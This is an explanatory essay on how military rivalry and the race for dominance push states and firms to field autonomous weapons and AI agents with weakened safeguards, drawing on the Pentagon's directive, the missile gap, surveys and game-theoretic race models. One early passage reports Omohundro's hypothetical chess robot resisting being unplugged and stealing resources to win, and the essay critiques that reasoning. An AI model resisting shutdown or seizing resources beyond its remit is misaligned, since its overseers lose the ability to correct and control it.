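# How military fear, the pursuit of dominance and dependence on infrastructure drive unsafe autonomous AI

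## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Many writers on AI governance argue that competition, especially military competition, leads states and companies to build such systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. They mean both weapons that pick their own targets and general-purpose AI models that write code, defend networks or draft battle plans.

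Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made an early version of the argument in *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014). He wrote that military and economic pressures were driving the rapid development of autonomous systems, and that those systems would probably behave in harmful ways unless people designed them very carefully. In February 2013 he had posted excerpts from the preprint on his website, including *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), which are detailed enough for readers to check his reasoning step by step.

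### From speed to harm

The argument begins with speed. A machine that refers every new decision to a person can act no faster than that person. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems are imminent*, lists settings where this delay is a disadvantage: share trading (where firms compete over milliseconds), the last moments of an online auction, missile defence and cyber warfare. He thought the pressure for autonomy was strongest in war, and cited a 2010 US Air Force report, which predicted that humans would be the weakest link in a wide array of systems by 2030, and a 2011 Pentagon report, which named full autonomy as the ultimate goal for ground weapons. Officials still raise the problem of speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told troops on 30 September 2026, as he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according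 to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

Next comes design. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, asks the reader to imagine writing the control software for Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. "Stop every rocket" will not do as a goal. Each interception uses two missiles at $50,000 apiece, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be heading for an empty field. The software has to weigh expected damage against expected cost. Economists represent such trade-offs with a "utility function", a number attached to each outcome, and they have shown that an agent whose choices fit no such function must sometimes act inconsistently. Over N steps, a fully rational system picks at each step the action a that gives the highest value of

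Σ U(s₁, …, s_N) · P(s₁, …, s_N | a₁, …, a_N)

on the assumption that it will choose its later actions the same way. The sum runs over everything the system might observe from then on, U is the utility of a sequence of observations s, and P is the probability of that sequence given the actions. Nobody can compute this for a realistic problem. With S possible observations and A possible actions, the work grows as N·Sᴺ·Aᴺ, so ten of each over ten steps already means about 10²¹ operations. Omohundro therefore expected designers to build approximations, and to get closer to the ideal as computers improved.

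The third step, the famous one, is that a system that maximises almost any goal acquires sub-goals its designer never wrote. Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power and money would improve its chess, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. He calls these tendencies "drives", and says a system will act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them".

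Finally, the software and infrastructure around an autonomous system are fragile. An arithmetic error in software destroyed a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, and a fault in alarm software caused the blackout of August 2003, which affected 50 million people in the north-eastern United States. Those were ordinary bugs, and a system that searched for weaknesses would find more. Computers were still mostly separate from physical infrastructure when Omohundro wrote, and he expected the damage to grow as they took control of more of it. His remedy was a sequence of limited systems with mathematically proven constraints, such as running only on specified hardware and shutting down under specified conditions. Each system would help to build and verify a more capable successor.

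The step about speed rests on real cases, but the step from Iron Dome to the chess robot is weak. Control software could be excellent at weighing missile use against damage without modeling its own off switch, and it cannot protect a switch it does not model. Omohundro answers that weak systems may be unable to act on the drives at first but will work to acquire the means to do so. This answer assumes much of the conclusion.

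Omohundro explains why people are in a hurry and why careless design would be dangerous, but not whether hurry makes designers careless. He comes closest when he notes that harmful systems, free of the limits that guarantee safety, use their resources more efficiently, so safe systems need more resources to keep up. If safety reduces performance, a competitor has a motive to skimp on it. Most later versions of the argument concentrate on that motive. They do not depend on the drives, because a weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier kills people whether or not it has such drives.

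### Autonomy, loops and safeguards

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually start from the definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which describes a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". For AI agents, autonomy means that a model receives a goal, then plans and takes the steps towards it, such as running code or sending commands, without a person approving each one. Such an agent may influence how weapons are used without ever controlling one. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes one supplier's vision of "agentic warfare", in which agents process incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders, and finds it unclear how the Pentagon's categories would classify this.

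Writers distinguish between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". In the first case, a person must start each action, which roughly matches what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon. In the second, the machine starts the action and a person can stop it, which roughly matches the Pentagon's "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. Horowitz (2016) listed the rapid-fire guns that defend ships at close range among the small number of supervised weapons already in service. How much a supervisor adds depends on the time available, and someone with two seconds to judge an incoming missile can do little more than press a stop button.

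Safeguards are meant to keep a system from causing unintended harm. They include testing, limits built into the design and rules on use, as well as human checks. An army could in principle take the operator out of the loop and double the testing, so more autonomy does not by definition mean less safety.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It bans no type of weapon. Designers must build each weapon so that its commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its attacks. Each system must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request input from the operator. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve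 it again before the forces field it.

The main exemption from that senior review covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they target objects such as missiles and drones, not people. The testing rules still apply to these systems, but the extra scrutiny is missing where the case for machine speed is strongest. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities or autonomous systems that are not weapons. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that it also does not apply to agencies other than the Pentagon, including the CIA.

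The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) differs from the later text in several places:

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive exemption | Supervised defence of crewed bases and platforms; no human targets | Objects only as targets; adds defence by remote network and defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not pick new targets itself | No such sentence; a weapon with any autonomous mode goes to senior review unless exempt |
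| Waiver for urgent military need | Can lift the review requirements except the legal review | Can lift all the review requirements; a separate paragraph still obliges the services to hold legal reviews |
| AI principles | None | Must follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI |

An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023) called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", and the experts who spoke to Breaking Defense saw no major new limits in it either. That seems right. Some edits loosen the rules and others tighten them, and up to 2023 the text alone gives little support to the idea that competition wears safeguards away. (In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military to speed up its use of AI, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, and told the Pentagon to update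 the directive.)

In the 2023 glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The Pentagon can therefore accept more risk without changing the wording.

### Why the definitions conflict

Neither version defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association noted the omission, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up such ambiguities. The vagueness is deliberate. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the setting.

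A second disagreement is over whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by what its owner lets it do. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can fly a whole mission by itself. According to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The Altius is arguably autonomous if classified by capability, but semi-autonomous if classified by how it is used. The Turkish Kargu-2 is similarly hard to classify. Its maker says strikes are a human operator's job, but some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report on the Libyan war that the drone had attacked without one.

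The Pentagon's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also blurred. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. If a commander sends a drone swarm against a formation and the tanks scatter before it arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one.

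Depending on the definition, autonomous weapons have existed for about thirty years or do not exist yet. In March 2026 Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* said that no weapon in use was yet fully autonomous. Four months later Just Security pointed to the V2U, a Russian drone that reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets without an operator. The article also said that Israel's Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, had arguably met the Pentagon's definition all along. A claim that the number of autonomous weapons is rising therefore means little unless it specifies a definition.

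### Three pressures and a chain of four links

Much of the argument rests on an older idea from international relations, the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot be sure that the arms are only for protection, so it arms too, and both end up less safe. The problem is worst when the same equipment serves for both defence and attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe a cyber version, in which states feel pressure to break into each other's networks before a crisis. Autonomy probably makes a rival's arms harder to judge, since a state can count drones by satellite but cannot see how much of the flying and aiming the software does.

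The argument is that three pressures drive unsafe autonomous AI. A government that fears a rival has reason to field fast machines before the rival does, whether or not the machines have been tested. A government or company that pursues dominance has reason to hurry even when nobody threatens it. A society that depends on infrastructure has reason to let machines defend its power grids and networks at machine speed, and this dependence then makes the machines hard to switch off.

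For any of the three to produce unsafe AI, four things have to be true in turn:

1. The pressure exists, and the people who decide feel it.
2. It raises demand for autonomy in particular, when they could have bought more missiles or hired more analysts.
3. Safeguards fall as a result.
4. Harm follows that better safeguards would have prevented.

The argument fails if any one of its steps fails. There are many speeches about arms races, but they support only the first step. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, went a step further when he said that America would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it found itself "at an operational disadvantage because they're operating at machine speed". His statement links fear to demand for autonomous weapons, but on its face it also expresses restraint.

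The third link is the hardest to establish. A commander who fears a rival also fears a weapon that fails in battle or fires on friendly troops, so competition creates a reason to test weapons as well as a reason to skip testing. Researchers use formal models of races to study when the reason to skip testing is stronger. The words "as a result" also matter, because a government can cut a testing office to save money or because it dislikes regulation, without thinking about a rival.

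### Why the risk is structural

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, most people divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse is when someone does harm with AI on purpose, for instance by faking a politician's voice. An accident is when a system behaves in a way that nobody intended. Both categories draw attention to the immediate cause of the harm, whether a culprit or a faulty machine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which comes from the surroundings and incentives that push even competent and well-meaning people towards dangerous choices. By their test, a cause is structural if the level of risk would have stayed about the same even if one person or organisation had behaved better.

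They illustrate the argument with Uber's fatal self-driving crash of early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they worried that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better sensors would not have removed that pressure. Regulators and courts can change such incentives within a country, but no authority can do so between countries, which makes the military case harder.

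In this argument, unsafe autonomous AI has a structural cause, which is the competition that makes a rushed system seem worth fielding. The resulting harm may look like an accident, and in Omohundro's version it usually is one, but competition explains why the system was fielded. Replacing one general, whether cautious or reckless, would not remove the rival. Faster weapons also add to the pressure that produced them, because they give each side less time to decide and more to fear.

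Some researchers don't treat structural risk as a separate category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats races as a "risk amplifier", which makes every other kind of risk more likely by bringing deployment forward, before systems are adequately tested. For the four-link chain, this is mostly a difference in classification. A more serious complaint is that "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked in the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. That would be a poor reading of the Uber case, where the engineers were under pressure and also chose to disable a brake.

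## How does fear of a rival lead a military to accept less safe systems?

Fear of a rival can weaken safeguards in two ways. Commanders may take people out of decisions because people are slow, and officials may send a weapon to the troops before testing is finished. Both decisions start from an estimate of what the rival has. Rivals hide their weapons, so the estimate is partly guesswork and can stay wrong for years.

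### The missile gap

Around 1960 many people in Washington believed in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. Moscow had announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched the first two Sputnik satellites that autumn. Late that year the CIA forecast 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and Air Force intelligence forecast 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

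The forecasts came down, but not far enough. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a formerly secret CIA history, compared the joint estimate that the US intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers that analysts later established:

| Launchers at the middle of the year | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
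| Joint estimate | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force estimate | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

When U.S. intelligence analysts wrote the estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the State Department published, they could see that the Soviets were testing missiles but had no evidence of whether or where Moscow was deploying them. So they reasoned from what Soviet leaders would probably want. They worked out how many missiles it would take to cripple American bomber bases, then judged how large a force Moscow would think worth paying for. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented. He assumed that Soviet planners reasoned from the worst case, as he did, and argued that they would distrust their own calculations, fear an American first strike, and therefore aim for "decisive military superiority" rather than stop at deterrence.

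By April 1960 a joint working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the known test range at Tyuratam. CIA analysts estimated that a large missile force would need up to 500,000 construction workers and would leave traces, which they were not finding. Air Force officers concluded that American intelligence was missing the evidence, so a search that found nothing could not reassure them. That August they raised their forecast for mid-1963 from 640 launchers to 700.

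Many people stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced in February 1959 that mass production had begun, and CIA analysts believed him. Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. High estimates also gave the Air Force a case for a larger budget and Democrats an issue for the 1960 election. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the scare partly to public comparisons between the most the Soviets might build and what the United States planned to build.

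Better sources ended the argument over the missile gap. American satellites returned their first usable photographs in August 1960. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence spying for the West, told his handlers that the gap was a hoax. The analysts had assumed the Soviets would deploy large numbers of the missile they kept testing, but its fuel could not stay in the tank for long, and Moscow had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model.

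The missile gap shows how fear can inflate an estimate, but it doesn't show fear weakening a safeguard, because the dispute was about how many missiles existed, not how well anyone had tested them. Not everyone assumed the worst. In February 1960 most of the agencies agreed that the Soviet effort was "not a crash program", and by the summer the Army and Navy were forecasting 200 launchers for mid-1963, more than double the true figure but much closer to it than the Air Force's forecast.

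### Software and the Beijing parade

Photographs could settle questions about a rival's missiles because launchers are large and stay in place, but software is harder to assess. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview recorded in October 2025 that planners can compare numbers of aircraft and tanks. But short of fighting, he said, they have no good way to find out whether their swarming algorithm is better than the enemy's. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) complain in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what a drone's targeting software can do and whether anyone has used it without human oversight. An engineer could find the Nvidia computing module inside a wrecked Russian Lancet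 drone and still not know how often its operators let it choose a target.

Scharre thinks this kind of ignorance could make leaders overconfident instead of afraid, because people tend to overestimate what AI can do, and a government that believes its own algorithms are superior has less reason to panic. People estimating a rival's abilities assume the worst when they expect to suffer more for guessing too low than too high.

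At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, Chinese forces displayed several models of drone that could fly autonomously beside fighter jets. The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026) reports, citing three US defence and intelligence officials, that Pentagon officials concluded the American programme for uncrewed combat drones was behind China's. The government pressed American companies to move faster. In March 2026, three months ahead of schedule, Anduril started to build Fury, a self-flying drone that looks similar to the Chinese ones, at a factory outside Columbus, Ohio. One defence official described the early start as part of an effort to close the gap.

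A rival displayed a weapon, officials inferred that they were behind, and a supplier hurried, which fits the theory well. But a parade reveals little about a weapon's software, and a government that stages one has the same motive to impress that Khrushchev had. A factory that opens six months after a parade was probably planned well before it, so the parade may explain some of the haste but not why the aircraft exists. We also can't tell from three months saved on a production line whether anyone shortened a test. Fury's ability to fly itself doesn't mean it can choose whom to attack, either.

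### When the human is the slowest part

Once machines can find and identify targets in a fraction of a second, most of the time before firing is spent waiting for a person to decide, so an enemy that lets its machines decide will shoot first. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, points out that, given the limits of AI at the time, people and machines working together would make better decisions than machines alone. But the better decision may come too late. Bob Work raised this problem in 2016 when he asked how the United States should respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that decided faster, even if they decided badly.

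If both sides automate for this reason, neither gains an advantage and both lose control. Their forces may escalate a fight before political leaders have understood it, and the fight becomes harder to stop. Scharre compares this with share trading, where algorithms that trade in milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes". Regulators responded by halting trading automatically when prices move too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt a war in the same way.

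This argument applies even to a system that has passed every trial, because a commander may still remove the human check from it. But it holds only in fights where a fast, bad decision beats a slow, good one. Missile defence is one example, and warships have had automatic modes for it since the 1980s, though crews have seldom used them in combat. The Patriot air defence system, which can also fire automatically, was involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. In much of the rest of war, a side does better to hit the right building two seconds later than to fire at the wrong one immediately.

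Scharre told Rodriguez that most drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled, and that the battlefield was probably decades away from becoming too fast for people. He expects that to happen first in cyber warfare, where attacks already move at machine speed.

### Why testing looks like delay

The second way a military loses safeguards is by rushing a weapon into service. An official worried about a rival can easily see the months that testing adds to the schedule, but not the accidents it prevents. AI makes this problem worse because it needs more testing than older equipment. Systems that learn from data can fail in new ways, and Scharre cites a 2019 review by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found the Pentagon's testing methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Developing better methods would also take time.

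His best evidence that a military will skip tests is the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. The programme planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow called vortex ring state, but carried out only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Even a slow bureaucracy can rush the testing that safety depends on. The F-35 fighter programme took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet the aircraft went into production before its first test flight, a decision that the Pentagon's top acquisition official later called "acquisition malpractice".

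Neither case involves a rival, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that fear of one leads a military to accept less safe systems. The Osprey's programme manager said that a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests, which is pressure from Congress and the budget calendar. The two aircraft show that the Pentagon sometimes cuts testing even when its own troops will be on board, but not whether fear of China would make it cut more. On that question, Scharre says only that militaries *may* accept more risk in order to field AI before their competitors.

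Fear of blame is a plausible reason for officials to accept less safe systems. They will be blamed if a rival pulls ahead, but if a weapon fails, they can say that the technology was new and the danger urgent. The missile gap is a good example of the blame officials face when a rival seems to be ahead. On 29 January 1960 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, appeared before a joint Senate hearing led by Lyndon Johnson, who wanted to know why the agency had changed how it measured the Soviet threat. The senators were angry that the figures had become less alarming, even though the estimate Dulles was defending was still 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961. Parkinson and Potter report that the senators' scepticism influenced the next several estimates.

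Officials have continued to talk this way. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief buyer, wrote in 2020 that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it." But blame can also make people careful, because a fatal crash, with its date and list of victims, is harder to dispute than a lag behind China. The incentive to hurry is strongest for an official who will have moved to another job by the time the weapon fails.

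### Is there an arms race?

Scharre's article mainly criticizes the phrase "AI arms race". He uses political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally rapid growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, caused by their competition. Spending normally grows 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10 per cent, sometimes 20 or 25. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, or 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion, so doubling its AI spending would have raised total spending by less than one per cent.

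The arithmetic is right, but the test suits battleships better than software. Software costs far less than an aircraft carrier, so two states could compete desperately over AI without their spending coming near Wallace's threshold. Scharre allows for this, saying that the states are caught in a security dilemma and that their contest over speed does resemble an arms race in the biological sense, in which predator and prey keep adapting to each other and neither gets ahead.

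His more important claim is that believing in a race can be dangerous even if there is no race. If American officials say they are racing China, Chinese officials have reason to hurry, and each side can then use the other's haste to excuse testing less. He advises governments to stop describing the competition as a race and to spend visibly on testing, so that rivals know they aren't skipping it. The missile gap makes his claim more credible, because that false belief shaped American politics for about four years.

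By October 2025 Scharre was calling the US–Chinese contest an "adoption competition". He put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and argued that getting a technology first or having the best version usually matters less than working out how to use it. Horowitz similarly objects to the older phrase, "arms race", because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and nobody talks about an arms race in electricity.

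The new name has both good and bad consequences for safety. An army that has to learn how to use a tool benefits from trials and exercises, so careful testing helps it win. But leaders can also order adoption and count it. In January 2026, for example, Hegseth told the services to "accelerate like hell". A unit can then report that it has adopted a system without learning much about how it fails.

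Fear of autonomous weapons may counteract fear of a rival. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, agree that Washington and Beijing each worry that restraint would give the other an advantage. They add that fear of nuclear catastrophe built public support for arms control, and hope fear of autonomous weapons will do the same.

### Does a rival's weapon change people's minds?

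Survey experiments can test part of the mechanism directly by telling some respondents that an adversary has autonomous weapons and comparing their answers with everyone else's. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes an early one. The political scientist Charli Carpenter had found in 2013 that a majority of Americans opposed such weapons. Horowitz found the same among respondents given no further information, but support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, for example because they would protect US troops. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) summarises the same research as evidence that international competition can also increase public support for developing and using fully autonomous weapons.

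Horowitz used a convenience sample, which does not represent the population, and he warned that many people have no settled opinion. Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that Horowitz's scenarios favoured autonomous weapons. Horowitz replied that he had told some respondents the weapons were no more effective than others, but conceded that he had never described them as worse. His experiment therefore did not test whether fear makes people accept a less safe weapon.

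*AI on the Battlefield*, a larger survey of 2,500 Americans, reports that people who perceive more competition from other countries are more likely to support autonomous weapons. People with favourable views of militarism and American hegemony are also more likely to support them, so a hawkish outlook could account for all of these opinions.

Other experiments suggest that people care more about mistakes. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion*, surveyed 999 US citizens and found that attitudes depended strongly on how error-prone the weapon seemed. They also ran an experiment with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, summarised in the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was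 a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, but the experiment did not test whether it mattered what weapons the enemy had.

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the services will draw future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI system against an enemy of similar strength. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's precision, its degree of autonomy, the number of civilians killed and which other country had adopted it. Officers rated their trust in the system after each description, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

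He had expected officers to trust AI more if adversaries used it too. They did not. Average trust was about 0.65 whether the other adopter was China, Russia, an ally or a partner, although virtually all the officers identified China and Russia as adversaries. Some even trusted the system less if China had it, because China might also have learned how to counter it. Other features had clear effects:

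| Change in the description | Change in trust (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy instead of shared human and machine control | −0.09 |
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of lowest | −0.31 |

This is evidence against the simple version of the argument, that officers stop worrying about a weapon's faults when they hear that China has it. But every description already involved a war against a powerful enemy and a system that some other country had adopted. Lushenko could therefore compare adoption by China with adoption by Saudi Arabia, but not adoption by a rival with adoption by no other country. He also asked about trust, meaning confidence that the system would perform as expected. An officer may distrust a weapon and still want it in service because the alternative looks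 worse, which is the choice Work described.

### But don't commanders want weapons that work?

Much of this evidence supports the most common objection to the argument, that commanders fear faulty weapons as well as rivals. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) found stronger opposition to these weapons among military personnel, veterans and their families than among the general public, and the strongest among active-duty troops. Scharre accepts that armed forces have powerful reasons to want systems they can trust. They often build equipment to stricter standards than civilian manufacturers do, even when this makes it heavier or harder to use, and senior American officers say they want people to stay in control.

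Still, the officers who want reliable weapons do not always decide what to buy. Lushenko notes that even senior officers may have no choice but to adopt AI once politicians and their own superiors have ordered it. Armed forces also tolerate accidents that would close an airline. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 US service members, nearly 32 per cent of all US military deaths. Most of those accidents happened inside the United States.

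Militaries also struggle to know whether a weapon is reliable. They can't try it on an enemy in peacetime, so even a commander who wants a dependable system has to rely on tests, which hurried programmes cut. Managers can deceive themselves as well as others. Scharre cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after NASA had gradually distorted its own sense of the risk.

The objection is therefore strongest for faults that show up early and often. If a drone crashes on every third training flight, its operators will refuse to take it to war, whatever China is doing. The objection is weaker for a rare fault that appears only when an enemy behaves in a way the trials didn't cover, because the weapon will seem reliable to its users. It is weakest in wartime, when Scharre thinks the temptation to cut testing could become acute, since a commander who is losing may have to choose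 between an untested weapon and none.

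## What do mathematical models of a race predict about safety?

A commander who fears both the enemy and a faulty weapon has to weigh one danger against the other, as does a company that fears both a competitor and a scandal. Researchers have built mathematical models of this choice, in which rivals compete to build a powerful technology, precautions slow them down, and carelessness can end in disaster. The models show what has to be true before a sensible competitor would cut its safeguards, but they are not evidence that anyone behaves this way.

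### One winner, and safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first general-purpose AI powerful enough to transform the world. Their model has five rules:

1. Each team has a capability c, which it can't change. Chance sets it between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
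3. A team's score is c − s, so every bit of safety costs the same amount of speed. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds.

The number e measures a team's enmity toward its rivals, from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

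Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of just under s − Δ, so that is roughly its payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and the laggard gets s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when

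s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the laggard to overtake. Its safety level is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e comes to more than 1. With a gap of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Laggard's payoff, whether it overtakes or stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
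| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

In the middle row, the leader keeps its safety at 0.4 to prevent the laggard from overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3, while staying behind would earn it only 0.25.

The more capable team wins in every row, as it would have if both teams had been careful, but the corner-cutting makes its AI more dangerous.

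Armstrong and colleagues then vary the number of teams, n, and what the teams know. The next table applies their formulas to maximum enmity and µ = 2, so the best possible team's lead over the worst is twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
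| Nothing, not even their own capability | µ/(en) | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between the top two | 42% | 67% |

A race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team then can't tell whether skimping on safety would win it the race. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes from close races, which are more common than races in which all the teams are weak.

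As an exception, open knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if everyone knows everything and 78 per cent if each team knows only about itself. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they reduce it when capability matters a great deal and is kept private, because a larger group is more likely to include a strong team that has no need to take risks.

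### Adding luck

If two teams are exactly level, the gap Δ is 0, so the formula Δ/e puts safety at 0 even if enmity is only 0.01. A model that predicts certain disaster from such mild rivalry is probably leaving something out. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out luck, so even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the same rules but give the slower side a chance. Their competitors are states building a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores (capability minus safety), the first state wins with probability

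exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

The number m measures "decisiveness", or how reliably the state with the better score wins. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 62 per cent when m is 5 and 99 per cent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the older one.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous. A state has little reason to drop a precaution if doing so barely improves its chances of winning, and as decisiveness (m) approaches 0, both states choose full safety. Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy makes the race safer. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, private knowledge is safer when m is above about 6, and open knowledge is safer below that. With open knowledge, states that discover they are far apart take more precautions, while states that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. The second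 effect is larger only when a small lead greatly improves a state's chances of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War examples. They treat the missile gap as a race with private information, in which Soviet boasts persuaded Americans that they were behind. Instead of giving up, the United States built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. They use Sputnik as an example of a close race in public, because its launch led President Eisenhower to speed up a delayed American satellite programme. Both cases show governments trying harder, but a bigger arsenal or an earlier launch doesn't show that they accepted less safety, which is what the model is about.

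Their atomic bomb example is more relevant. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. Once the estimates narrowed and success looked likely, the US government spent heavily on the project. It went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the prediction about decisiveness. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen, and physicists did check Teller's fear and calculated that it was improbable.

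In another version of the model, the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. This raises the risk because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version is more realistic for weapons, since when two armies both field autonomous drones, either side's drones can start a war by accident.

### When safer technology raises the risk

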